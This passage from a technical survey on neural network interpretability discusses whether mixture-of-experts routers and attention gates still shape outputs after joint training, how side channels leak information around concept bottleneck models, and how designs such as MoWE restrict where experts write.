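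The weights don't show what the outputs contain, and they depend on very little of that content. In Motif 3, a token's four streams hold 16,384 numbers. At each step, the network computes 24 weights (four read, four write and 16 mixing) from one linear projection of the normalised streams, so at most 24 of the 16,384 directions can affect the weights. With attention residuals, only one direction in each rescaled output affects its score. As with an expert router, two tokens can have identical weights while the vectors carried forward differ in almost every other way.

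The mixing weights could still be legible, as some routing is, if particular patterns reliably went with particular kinds of text and predicted what the model would do. Researchers could test this with the methods they use for experts, by describing when a layer reads heavily from a given stream and checking the description on new text. They would also need to change the weights and measure the effect on the output. Peng and colleagues changed the streams while keeping the mixing weights fixed, so their results show how much the streams matter but not how much the mixing decisions do.

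There is also no reason to expect ordinary training to give each stream a topic that a person could name, because it rewards only better predictions. The streams in Peng and colleagues' model ended up with overlapping roles. A developer who wants streams with distinct meanings may have to train for them, for example by giving each stream its own objective.

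## Does joint training make a gate matter less?

Developers usually train a gate together with the rest of the network, which is much larger and can adapt to whatever the gate does. This adaptation reduces the benefit of good gating choices. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) calls this routing absorption.

Suppose a model has two experts, and its gate sends maths tokens and cookery tokens to them at random. Each expert receives both kinds of token and, if it is large enough, learns to handle both. A better gate could now send all the maths to one expert, but the model would gain little, because both experts have already learned maths.

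Joint training can make a gate matter less even without a bypass, because the selected experts can adapt so that the choice among them has less effect. Random routing does little harm whether the cause is this absorption or a bypass, but removing the experts does great harm only if they, rather than a bypass, were doing the computation.

### Gates on attention

Aquino-Michaels studied gates on attention rather than on experts. Each token in the main model can draw on up to 512 positions in the text, and the gate multiplies each link by a number between zero and one. About 393,000 of the model's 31 million parameters are in the gates. In the control condition, the gates kept their random starting weights throughout.

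The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) with learned gates and with frozen random ones. The last five rows come from experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model with 28 layers.

| Model | Trained besides the gates | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | Everything | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| 31 million parameters | Nothing | 37.29 | 46.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gates in one layer | Attention in that layer | 8.80 | 8.80 |
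| Qwen3-1.7B, gates in all layers | Nothing | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gates in all layers | 2 layers | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gates in all layers | 4 layers | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gates in all layers | 8 layers | 10.48 | 17.40 |

When the whole small model trained together with its gates, learning the gates lowered perplexity by only 2.2%. Part of that could be chance, since each kind had three runs and the learned runs had a standard deviation of 0.60. Aquino-Michaels also reports that removing the trained gates, or replacing their scores with noise, had little effect. When the gates were added to a finished model with its other weights frozen, learning them lowered perplexity by 20%. This is what absorption predicts, because a frozen network can't adapt to a bad gate.

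But the frozen experiment doesn't show that the gates learned to choose well. The same model had a perplexity of 37.32 with no gates, and 46.00 when it kept only each token's 64 strongest links. The learned gates reached 37.29, so they can't have been blocking most of the attention. They may have learned to leave it nearly unchanged, while the random gates kept distorting it.

A separate test is better evidence that gates can learn real choices from a frozen network. Aquino-Michaels trained gates to imitate the finished model's attention, then kept only the 64 links per token that the gates scored highest. After 1,000 training steps, perplexity was 48.83, close to the 46.00 obtained by keeping the strongest links.

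The same kind of selection failed in the model that had trained with soft gates. New gates identified its strongest links almost as accurately as in the ordinary model, but keeping only those links gave a perplexity of 601.6, compared with 48.6 for the ordinary model. The jointly trained network had evidently adapted to having all its links partly open. The result doesn't establish that it had adapted to its own gates' particular choices, because the test changed both which links stayed open and how strongly they counted.

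Random masks that changed at every training step didn't prevent adaptation either. Even after Aquino-Michaels removed the masks, a model trained this way had a perplexity of 78.19, about twice that of the ordinary model.

### How far does this result extend?

The Qwen3 results with gates in every layer are the clearest sign of absorption. As more layers became trainable, the perplexity gap between random and learned gates fell from 31.6 to 6.9, almost entirely because the models with random gates improved. With eight trainable layers, perplexity was still 66% higher with random gates than with learned ones. Nobody has shown that the gap would close if all 28 layers were trainable.

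The tie at 8.80 is weaker evidence. The same training without gates gave 8.70, so gating that one layer made the result only slightly worse. Aquino-Michaels doesn't report a version with the layer's attention frozen, so random gates in a single layer might do little harm even when the network can't adapt.

Aquino-Michaels suggests that absorption happens because the rest of the network has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates. The experiments don't test this. Making more layers trainable changes both the ratio and which parts of the network can repair the damage. The one experiment that varied the size of the gates kept the rest of the model frozen, so absorption couldn't occur.

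One author did all of this work on fairly small models, and the Qwen3 experiments fine-tuned a finished model for 5,000 steps instead of training one from scratch. Attention gates also differ from expert routers. All links in an attention layer use the same projection weights, so one change to those weights can compensate for many bad choices. Each expert has its own weights, which have to adapt to the tokens that expert receives.

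### Fixed routers for experts

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the learned router in an MoE model with a fixed table that assigned each vocabulary token to one expert. With 64 experts in a single layer, the fixed table gave a perplexity of 23.16 on Reddit discussions, compared with 23.65 for the learned router of a Switch Transformer and 24.90 for a dense model. The learned router did better in some other settings, including one with 16 experts in each of five layers.

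The table is arbitrary, but it always sends a given word to the same expert, so the expert can specialise in that word. When Roller and colleagues assigned experts by position in the text instead, perplexity was 25.07, slightly worse than the dense model. So the experts couldn't adapt usefully to every fixed rule.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) compared hash routing with two kinds of learned routing across 168 models, including dense ones. The main learned method, which also evens out the load on experts, consistently beat hash routing. The benefit of having experts at all shrank as the underlying dense model grew, but it shrank least for the main learned method. For models trained on 130 billion tokens, the fitted formula predicts that routing stops helping at 937 billion parameters with that method and at 83 billion with hashing.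 Aquino-Michaels cites the paper as showing that the benefit of good routing shrinks as experts grow, which isn't quite what it found. If anything, the results suggest that learning the router becomes more valuable in larger models.

Two studies from 2026 include frozen routers that still read the token's vector but have random weights. *Self-Routing* used a GPT-2-sized model with eight experts per layer. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) used a smaller model with 1,024 very simple experts per layer. The table gives their perplexities on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. The two columns aren't comparable with each other.

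| Routing | *Self-Routing* | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear router | 26.7 | 32.76 |
| Learned router based on angles | Not tested | 33.93 |
| Frozen random router | 27.0 | 35.03 |
| Hash of the token's position | Not tested | 36.04 |
| New random choice each time | 34.6 | Not tested |
| Dense model | 33.6 | 34.49 |

In the first study, freezing the router barely hurt performance, but choosing experts at random each time made the model perform worse than the dense model, even though it ran two full-size experts per token and so did more computation. Learned routing clearly beat random routing, but so did a frozen router whose choices depend on the token.

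In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, having experts helped only if the router was learned. Their dense model, which does the same amount of computation per token, beat both the frozen router and the hash. That makes the loss of 1.1 to 2.1 points from removing learned routing look more serious than their description of it as graceful suggests. The frozen and hash results come from one run each, but they trail the best angle-based router by at least four times the largest variation between runs.

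A bigger learned router also helped. Giving the angle-based router about as many parameters as the linear one lowered perplexity from 33.93 to 33.14, whereas making the experts bigger raised it to 34.92. This fits the idea that the gate's size matters, but a bigger router can also make finer distinctions. Comparing frozen routers of different sizes would help separate these explanations, but Ternovtsii and Bilak didn't do this.

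### The network can learn to steer a frozen router

A frozen router with random weights still chooses experts based on the vector it receives, so earlier layers can learn to produce vectors that it sends to suitable experts. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) proposed this explanation after finding that frozen routers in each layer did almost as well as learned ones.

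The algebra shows how easy this can be. Let R₀ be the frozen router's weights and R the weights that training would otherwise have found. If the earlier layers add a vector δ to u such that

R₀δ = (R − R₀)u

then the frozen router's scores are R₀(u + δ) = Ru, exactly those of the learned router. Such a δ always exists if the rows of R₀ are linearly independent, as random rows nearly always are when there are fewer experts than dimensions. With eight experts and 768 dimensions, δ needs at most eight directions and leaves the other 760 unchanged. In practice the network doesn't compute a correction like this. It can learn vectors that suit the frozen router from the start.

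*Self-Routing* is an extreme case of this. It removes the router's weights and uses eight entries of the token's vector as the scores. Its loss averaged 2.712 over three training runs, compared with 2.711 over three runs with a learned router. In the trained model, tokens that went to the same expert formed clearer groups in those eight entries than in others, so the network had learned to encode its routing decisions in the entries the gate uses.

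This adaptation happens before the gate and makes the gate's weights unimportant, but not its choices. It may also help explain why freezing the router did more harm in Ternovtsii and Bilak's model. Their angle-based router works on only 64 numbers per token, so the earlier layers can't set all 1,024 scores independently.

A fixed router may also slow training without changing the final result much. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small models with four experts learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. All five models with learned routers reached 99% accuracy, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. With frozen random routing, four of five succeeded, after about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance after 40,000. On a related task, the researchers removed the feed-forward part and found no clear difference in accuracy between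 learned and random routing, which suggests that the router didn't affect how much the models relied on attention.

### A small training gap doesn't mean an unused gate

As with shared experts, a finished model may depend heavily on its gate even if training with a different gate would have worked just as well.

Roller and colleagues' most extreme experiment shows how much more important a gate's choices can become when the experts adapt to them. They assigned experts by the next token, which a real model wouldn't know, and perplexity fell from 24.90 to 1.97. Each of the 64 experts handled only about 125 of the 8,008 possible next tokens, so the choice of expert revealed much of the answer.

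The model behind Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison is a more ordinary case. Five versions of the angle-based routing gave nearly the same perplexity, so the choice between them hardly mattered. But the finished model's output still depended on where the gate sent a token. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, which studies the same trained models, found that steering tokens towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts.

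Better expert choices can also still help after joint training. When Yoon and colleagues retrained a single router in a finished model, with everything else frozen, the model solved slightly more problems. This parallels the frozen attention experiments, though the gain was much smaller. The benefit of a learned router may also be small for reasons other than absorption. The router gets no direct training signal from experts it doesn't select, and routers seem to specialise more slowly beside shared experts.

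### What this means for a readable gate

A developer might replace a learned router with a rule that people can understand, such as sending each language to its own experts, and find that the model performs as well as before. Equal performance doesn't show that the model uses the gate, because the experts may all have learned to do the same work, or the computation may have moved to a bypass.

Readable rules can also make performance worse. In the multilingual experiments of *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, sending different languages to different experts worked less well than expected. Roller and colleagues found that grouping similar tokens on the same expert gave a perplexity of 23.90, compared with 23.22 for random assignment and 23.17 for spreading similar tokens across different experts. They suggest that similar tokens are the hardest to tell apart and therefore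 benefit from separate experts. If so, the groups that people can name most easily may not be the most useful to the model.

The label given to a gate's direction can also stop being accurate during joint training. If a gate reads a direction that stands for medical content, earlier layers may learn to write other content there because the experts behind the gate are useful for that content too, so the developer has to check the label again on the finished model. A gate that depends only on the token's ID, or on a label supplied from outside the model, avoids this problem, but the experts can still adapt to the gate.

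Routing inputs at random in the finished model would test whether it uses its gate. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) applied this test to an image model, one router at a time. The model depended heavily on the routers in its last two MoE layers, and most on the first of the two. Training a second model from the start with an arbitrary fixed gate would separately test whether the readable rule was worth choosing.

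## What happens when an interpretable bottleneck is given a side channel?

It is usually hard to check whether part of a network still has its intended meaning after training. Concept bottleneck models make this easier because their training data include the correct values for the readable part. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "red breast" or "short beak" for a photo of a bird, and then predicts its answer, the species, from those concepts alone:

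ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the photo, g is the network that predicts the concepts, ĉ is the list of concept values, and f is the final predictor, often a single linear layer. A person can also correct a concept. If the model misses the red breast, a birdwatcher can set that value to "yes" and rerun f to predict the species.

### Why do designers add a side channel?

A concept bottleneck model works well only if its concepts include everything in the input that matters for the answer. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested a case where they don't. The CIFAR-100 images show 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, and the researchers used the groups as concepts. Knowing the group still leaves five candidates, so even perfect concepts allow only 20% accuracy. Their bottleneck model reached 11%, and adding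 a side channel raised accuracy to 60%.

A side channel is a set of unlabelled numbers ψ(x) that the network computes from the input and passes to the final predictor along with the concepts:

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x))

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice, because labelling is expensive and developers can't foresee every concept a task will require.

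A side channel can help even if the concepts are complete. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear layer can't compute this from the two concepts. But if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", the linear layer only has to add them.

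### Two kinds of leakage

Information can get around the named concepts in two ways. First, the side channel can repeat or replace them. Suppose it contains a number that is 1 for robins and 0 for all other birds. The final predictor could identify robins from that number alone. The list of concepts would still be accurate, but changing "red breast" from "yes" to "no" would not affect the answer.

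The second is that the concept values themselves carry extra information, which can happen without any side channel. Researchers define this leakage using mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ the predicted value and Y the correct answer.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of robins and bullfinches, all with red breasts. The true label for the concept "red breast" is always "yes", so it gives 0 bits of information about the species. If the model outputs 0.99 for every robin and 0.90 for every bullfinch, both values round to "yes" and its concept predictions are 100% accurate. Yet the exact value identifies the species, so it gives 1 bit. A user who changed 0.90 to 1 to confirm that a bullfinch has a red breast could change the predicted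 species to robin.

### What happens when the concepts are wrong?

Zabounidis and colleagues measured the first kind of leakage by changing the concepts and the side channel separately. They first gave the final predictor the correct concepts, then the concepts predicted for a different, randomly chosen image. In the last test, they kept the original concepts and gave the side channel random values. Besides CIFAR-100, they used CUB, which has photos of 200 bird species, and OAI, a set of knee X-rays that the model grades for arthritis. The table shows accuracy in each case.

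| Dataset and side channel | Normal | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB, none | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| CUB, plain | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CUB, with penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| OAI, none | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
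| OAI, plain | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| OAI, with penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

With a plain side channel, the model made little use of the concepts. On CUB, the concepts alone were enough for 75% accuracy, but once the model had a side channel, replacing a bird's concepts with another bird's lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

Researchers often test these models by supplying the correct concepts and checking whether accuracy improves. That test would not have revealed this, since accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. Correct concepts can settle close decisions even if the side channel overrides incorrect concepts. The CUB labels also make the test easier to pass, because researchers usually clean them by giving all birds of a species the same list of concepts, so the correct list almost identifies the species. With the original, noisier labels, correct concepts raised the accuracy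 of the plain side-channel model only from 76% to 77%.

The penalty in the table discourages the side channel from carrying information about the concepts. During training, a helper network predicts the side-channel values from the concepts. The penalty rises if these predictions fit the values from the same image better than those from other images. With this penalty, the model depended heavily on both paths on CIFAR-100 and lost no accuracy. On OAI, random side-channel values no longer made much difference, but the model was slightly less accurate than one without a side channel. On CUB, when the model was given another bird's concepts, its accuracy was 19% with the penalty, but still 60–61% with two simpler methods that remove only linear correlations.

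Some of the drop in scores with a random side channel may come from what Li and Janson call spoofing, so the low scores don't mean that the concepts contributed almost nothing.

### Scoring dependence on the side channel

Debot and Marra instead replace the side channel with a constant, either its average value or one that the model learns. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same:

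SIS = share of inputs where f(ĉ, ψ(x)) and f(ĉ, z̄) give the same answer

Here z̄ is the constant. A score of 100% means that removing the side channel never changes an answer. Training includes a penalty, meant to raise the score, that grows with the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel.

The experiments tested several designs on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photos of celebrities, and on MNIST-Addition, where a model adds two handwritten digits. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are the digits, so a flexible final predictor can compute the sum from them alone. Even so, models trained only for accuracy scored low on independence from the side channel on both datasets. With the penalty, flexible models learned to add the digits accurately without the side channel. Most models with simpler predictors could be either accurate or independent of the side channel,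 but not both.

On CelebA, the penalty could increase independence from the side channel with little loss of accuracy. Among models with a linear final predictor, the most accurate reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Two existing methods for encouraging models to use their concepts, one of which randomly switched off the side channel during training, improved the independence score less.

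SIS is easy to understand, but a high score can mislead. Two unrelated predictors that each answer "yes" 80% of the time will agree on 68% of inputs, so a score of 68% can be no better than chance.

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the concepts determine the answer. Suppose a concept c and a side channel z are both 1 for half of the inputs and both 0 for the rest, and the model answers "yes" if

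c + 1.5z > 1.25

Replacing z with its average of 0.5 changes no answers, because the sum is 1.75 when c is 1 and 0.75 when c is 0. The SIS is therefore 100%. But whenever c and z disagree, the answer follows z, so correcting c would have no effect. To detect this, researchers also need to test the model with wrong concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues did. In Debot and Marra's experiments, the penalty made models respond better to corrected concepts, so this extreme case may be rare in practice.

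### Should the side channel be separate from the concepts?

Zabounidis and colleagues use their penalty to try to keep information about the concepts out of the side channel, while Debot and Marra use theirs to try to make the model's answers depend less on the side channel, whatever it contains. Debot and Marra argue that separating the side channel from the concepts is neither enough nor always necessary. A side channel with no information about the concepts can still determine most answers using information that the concepts lack, as it must on CIFAR-100.

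Separating the side channel from the concepts can break a model. Concept Memory Reasoner, one of the designs tested, has a set of readable logic rules, and its side channel selects which rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, a side channel with no information about them would have to choose rules at random.

This design resembles an MoE block in which people can read the experts but not the router. The selected rule shows how the model got from the concepts to the answer, but not why the model selected that rule. In the extreme case, the side channel could select between a rule that always gives "yes" and one that always gives "no", and the concepts would have no influence on the answer.

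### Do models without a side channel leak?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary concept bottleneck models don't restrict information in the way their name suggests. Training rewards each concept value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information.

The test left some known features out of the concept list. It then measured how much the model's internal concept values revealed about these features beyond what the true concepts revealed, as a share of the total uncertainty about the features. Another version of the model was trained with a penalty that pushes each value towards a fixed target for its concept, so two birds with red breasts should get nearly the same value. The table compares the ordinary model with the one trained under the strictest penalty.

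| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The clearest cases are MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the task was to identify an object's shape. All models predicted every concept correctly, so a user would have seen nothing wrong. But when the penalty removed the leak, accuracy fell by 75 percentage points on MPI3D and about 70 on Shapes3D, so most of the ordinary model's success came from information that its concept list didn't show.

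The effect was much smaller on the other three datasets, where removing or reducing the leak lowered performance by 2 to 4 points. The penalty barely reduced the measured leakage on CIFAR-10, so it didn't create a strict bottleneck there either. On CUB and AwA2 (photos of animals), there was little leakage to begin with, about as much as in an ordinary network without concepts.

The claim that there was never a bottleneck is also too broad. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) reports almost no leakage in models that round each concept to 0 or 1 and train the concept network separately from the final predictor. Such a model would give both the robin and the bullfinch exactly 1, and training the species predictor would not change the concept values. Leakage is mainly a problem when the two parts train together and the concept network passes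 unrounded values to the predictor.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues also turn the definition of leakage into a score for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. In the example with robins and bullfinches, the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A model's score is the average over its concepts. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true concepts do.

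These leakage scores can detect differences between models that are equally accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a set of artificial images, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. Their training differed only in how much weight it gave to the concepts. The researchers then gave each model the true concept values and compared its accuracy with that of a final predictor trained on true concepts. One model did just as well, but the other was 67 percentage points worse because it relied on the extra information in its own concept values. Both leakage scores were higher for that model.

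Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K, a set of skin images, to 0.84. It was 0.72 on CUB. The score is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace the test.

CTL can also miss leakage because it compares amounts of information, not content. If a predicted concept loses half a bit of its proper information about the answer and gains half a bit of something else, the two changes cancel and the score is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the predicted concepts add once the true concepts are known:

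I(Y;Ĉ | C)

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare how well they predict the answer. In tests on artificial data, this estimate generally fell as leakage decreased. But it depends on how good the classifiers are, and it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

### Is some leakage worth having?

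Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage, but should check that the model still responds sensibly when people correct its concepts. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't be accurate or fully explain the right answer, because its concepts lack some of the necessary information.

The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack and each concept's own information is in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures how well the model predicts the answer given all the correct concepts.

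The main test used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed numbers in its side channel reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model became more accurate as it received more correct concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the non-leaky model's top five. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one.

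This is good evidence that a large side channel doesn't have to make concepts useless. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models make predictions in the same way, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the side channel often matters, since the leaky model was right and the non-leaky model wrong on at least a quarter of the test images. For those images, the concepts probably explain only part of the leaky model's predictions.

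Responding to corrections is not enough to show that a model depends on its concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues also gave the final predictor the correct concepts during training. Their plain side-channel models improved when given correct concepts after training, but wrong concepts hardly affected them. Espinosa Zarlenga's models may do better, but only testing them with wrong concepts would show whether they do.

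How much leakage is acceptable depends on what users do with the concepts. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and has learned to encode signs of the cancer's spread in its value for the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrected the grade could unknowingly change this hidden information too. If a separate side channel carried the information instead, correcting the grade would leave it unchanged, which is one reason to prefer an open side channel to concept values that carry extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may also help a model rely on misleading patterns in its training data, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

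### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* applies a similar idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before the model predicts a word, it rebuilds its internal vector as a sum of three parts:

h = k + d + e

The first part, k, comes from about 33,000 concepts that have labels in the training data. The second, d, comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers during training. The third, e, is the remainder. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the word scores are a linear function of this sum, so each score splits exactly into the contributions of individual concepts and the remainder.

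Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the design as cutting the direct path from the internal vector to the output, so that every prediction must go through concepts. But the remainder e is a side channel, and the discovered concepts are in effect side channels too, because nobody decided in advance what they should mean.

Even with an exact split, the share of the output that comes from named concepts depends on how we count negative contributions. Suppose the named concepts, k, add 5 to a word's score, while the unnamed parts, d and e, subtract 3 and 1, for a final score of 1. The named concepts then contribute five times the final score, but 56% of the total if we ignore the signs. Neither figure measures how often the model would choose another word without the unnamed parts. Researchers could measure that with a test like SIS, by replacing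 d and e with their averages and counting how many predicted words stay the same.

The labels are also less precise than those for birds. They apply to whole passages, and a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent". A passage labeled "legal" contains many words that have nothing to do with law, so the label can't show whether the concept has the right value at each word. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports typical coherence scores of 0.35–0.45 for named concepts and 0.20–0.30 for discovered ones, with a large overlap. By this measure, labels help only modestly.

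A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The linear output addresses part of this objection, since changing a concept's contribution necessarily changes the word scores. But the concepts could still leak information. An ordinary transformer computes their values, so the value for "legal" could carry information unrelated to law that affects the next word.

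### What carries over to a router?

Most of these measures don't apply to an MoE router because its choices have no correct labels. Researchers can check whether a bird has a red breast, but they have no independent way to check which expert is right for a colon token. Without a true value C, they can't calculate I(C;Y) or say how much extra information the router's choice carries. They also can't correct that choice as a birdwatcher would correct a wrongly predicted concept.

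Descriptions of experts don't fill this gap. RouterInterp, for example, fits its descriptions to the router's existing choices. They can be tested on new text, but they aren't an independent standard for what the router should have chosen.

SIS also assumes that the model can produce an answer from the readable path alone. The choice of experts isn't enough, because the selected experts still need the token's vector as input. Replacing that vector with an average would remove this input along with the bypass. The score could work for a shared expert, though. Researchers could replace the shared expert's output with its average and count how many predictions stay the same.

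The tests that substitute wrong values carry over most directly to gated modules, because they don't require labels. Giving a bird model another bird's concepts is much like sending a token to the experts chosen for another token. In both cases, the researcher changes the recorded path, leaves the bypass unchanged, and measures how often the answer changes.

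## Can a network be built so that less passes around its gates?

Practical MoE models need skip connections and attention, so at least two bypasses around their routers will remain. Developers can still remove other bypasses, restrict where experts and streams write, or try to describe what the bypasses carry.

### Removing the shared expert

The simplest option is to leave out the shared expert. This seems to do little harm, and Li, Ma and colleagues' random-routing test suggests that omitting it makes a model's predictions depend more on the router.

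A shared expert may account for much of a layer's influence on a model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has a shared expert in each of its 30 layers. They built attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each neuron influenced a prediction. On 23 short prompts, the routed experts together rarely accounted for more than half of a layer's influence. In layers 25 to 29, no routed neuron was influential enough to stay in the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that the method itself may be responsible.

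If a model is trained without a shared expert, other parts of it have to do the work that expert would have done. Some of that work may go to routed experts that run for almost every token, like the "standing committees" that Wang, Xu and colleagues reported. If so, removing the shared expert may not make the routing record much more informative. A developer who wants to keep the shared expert could instead penalise the model for relying on it, as some designers of concept models do with side channels.

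### Giving each expert its own place to write

In a standard MoE block, every selected expert can change every entry, or coordinate, of a token's vector. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, divide the coordinates among the experts. In their design, MoWE, each selected expert reads the whole vector u but writes only to its own coordinates:

yⱼ = gⱼEⱼ(u) if the router selects expert j

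yⱼ = 0 otherwise

Here yⱼ is the block's output at expert j's coordinates, and the gate weights gⱼ of the selected experts add up to one.

The largest MoWE model has 768 coordinates and 768 tiny experts in each layer, so each expert changes one coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token. A routing record therefore shows which 38 coordinates the block could change and which 730 it left unchanged.

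Suppose a token's vector is (5, 1, 2, 7), expert 1 adds 0.6 to the first entry, and expert 3 adds −0.2 to the third. The result is (5.6, 1, 1.8, 7). The record shows where both changes occurred, but 5 of the 5.6 came through the skip connection.

With as many experts as coordinates, the router could in principle respond to almost every direction of the vector, leaving almost no router-blind part. But its selection is still a coarse summary of the vector, because choosing 38 of 768 experts can convey at most about 214 bits, while the vector takes up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per coordinate.

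### A task with known causes

Mankash and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data. Each example has a 256-bit input, a 128-bit target and one of 32 hidden causes, which determines which bits in each are likely to be on. The model predicts the target from the input, without access to the cause's label. The researchers compared a dense model, a standard MoE model and a MoWE model. Both MoE designs had 32 experts, and each MoWE expert owned four of the 128 coordinates.

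They then scored how strongly each coordinate, and each group of four, correlated with each cause. For an ablation measure, they zeroed one group at a time and scored how much the loss rose for each cause. If p₁ to p₃₂ are one coordinate's or group's scores, rescaled to add up to one, then

purity = the largest pᵢ

effective number of causes = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four causes have equal scores and the rest score zero, purity is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If a coordinate responds to only one cause, both are 1.

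MoWE had higher purity and fewer effective causes than the other two models, both for coordinates and for groups. Zeroing one of its groups also harmed predictions for a narrower set of causes than zeroing a group in the standard MoE. In both models, the router's selections conveyed about 3.0 of a possible 3.5 nats of information about the cause, so the clearer separation seems to come from where the experts wrote rather than from better routing.

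All three models predicted 97.8% of the target bits correctly, the most that the random noise in the targets allows, so this task can't show how much the restriction hurts performance.

### The cost in a language model

The researchers also trained language models with 19 layers on 10 billion tokens of science text and code, with two runs per design. To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from 20 passages where it was most active and scored the description on 20 others. If r is that score and q is the score of a description borrowed from another coordinate, then

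specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

As a control, they rotated the vectors, which replaces the model's own coordinates with random directions.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

Only MoWE's coordinates were easier to describe than random directions. In the standard MoE, broad descriptions often fitted many coordinates equally well. But MoWE's loss was 0.197 higher than the standard MoE's, equivalent to an 18% lower probability for the correct token. Some of that gap may arise because MoWE had a quarter fewer parameters and did 3% less computation.

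To test whether the coordinates affect predictions, the team gave the model the prompt "A right angle is 90", and it assigned "degrees" a probability of 0.715 as the continuation. From the 722 coordinates active at the last token, they chose a path of four whose descriptions concerned numbers and measurements. Zeroing all four lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79. Zeroing random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95% of cases.

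Yet the probability fell only to 0.670, when it would have fallen to about 0.29 if the other words' scores had stayed the same. Most of the drop in the answer's score must therefore have been shared by the competing words, and the model could still reach the answer without this path.

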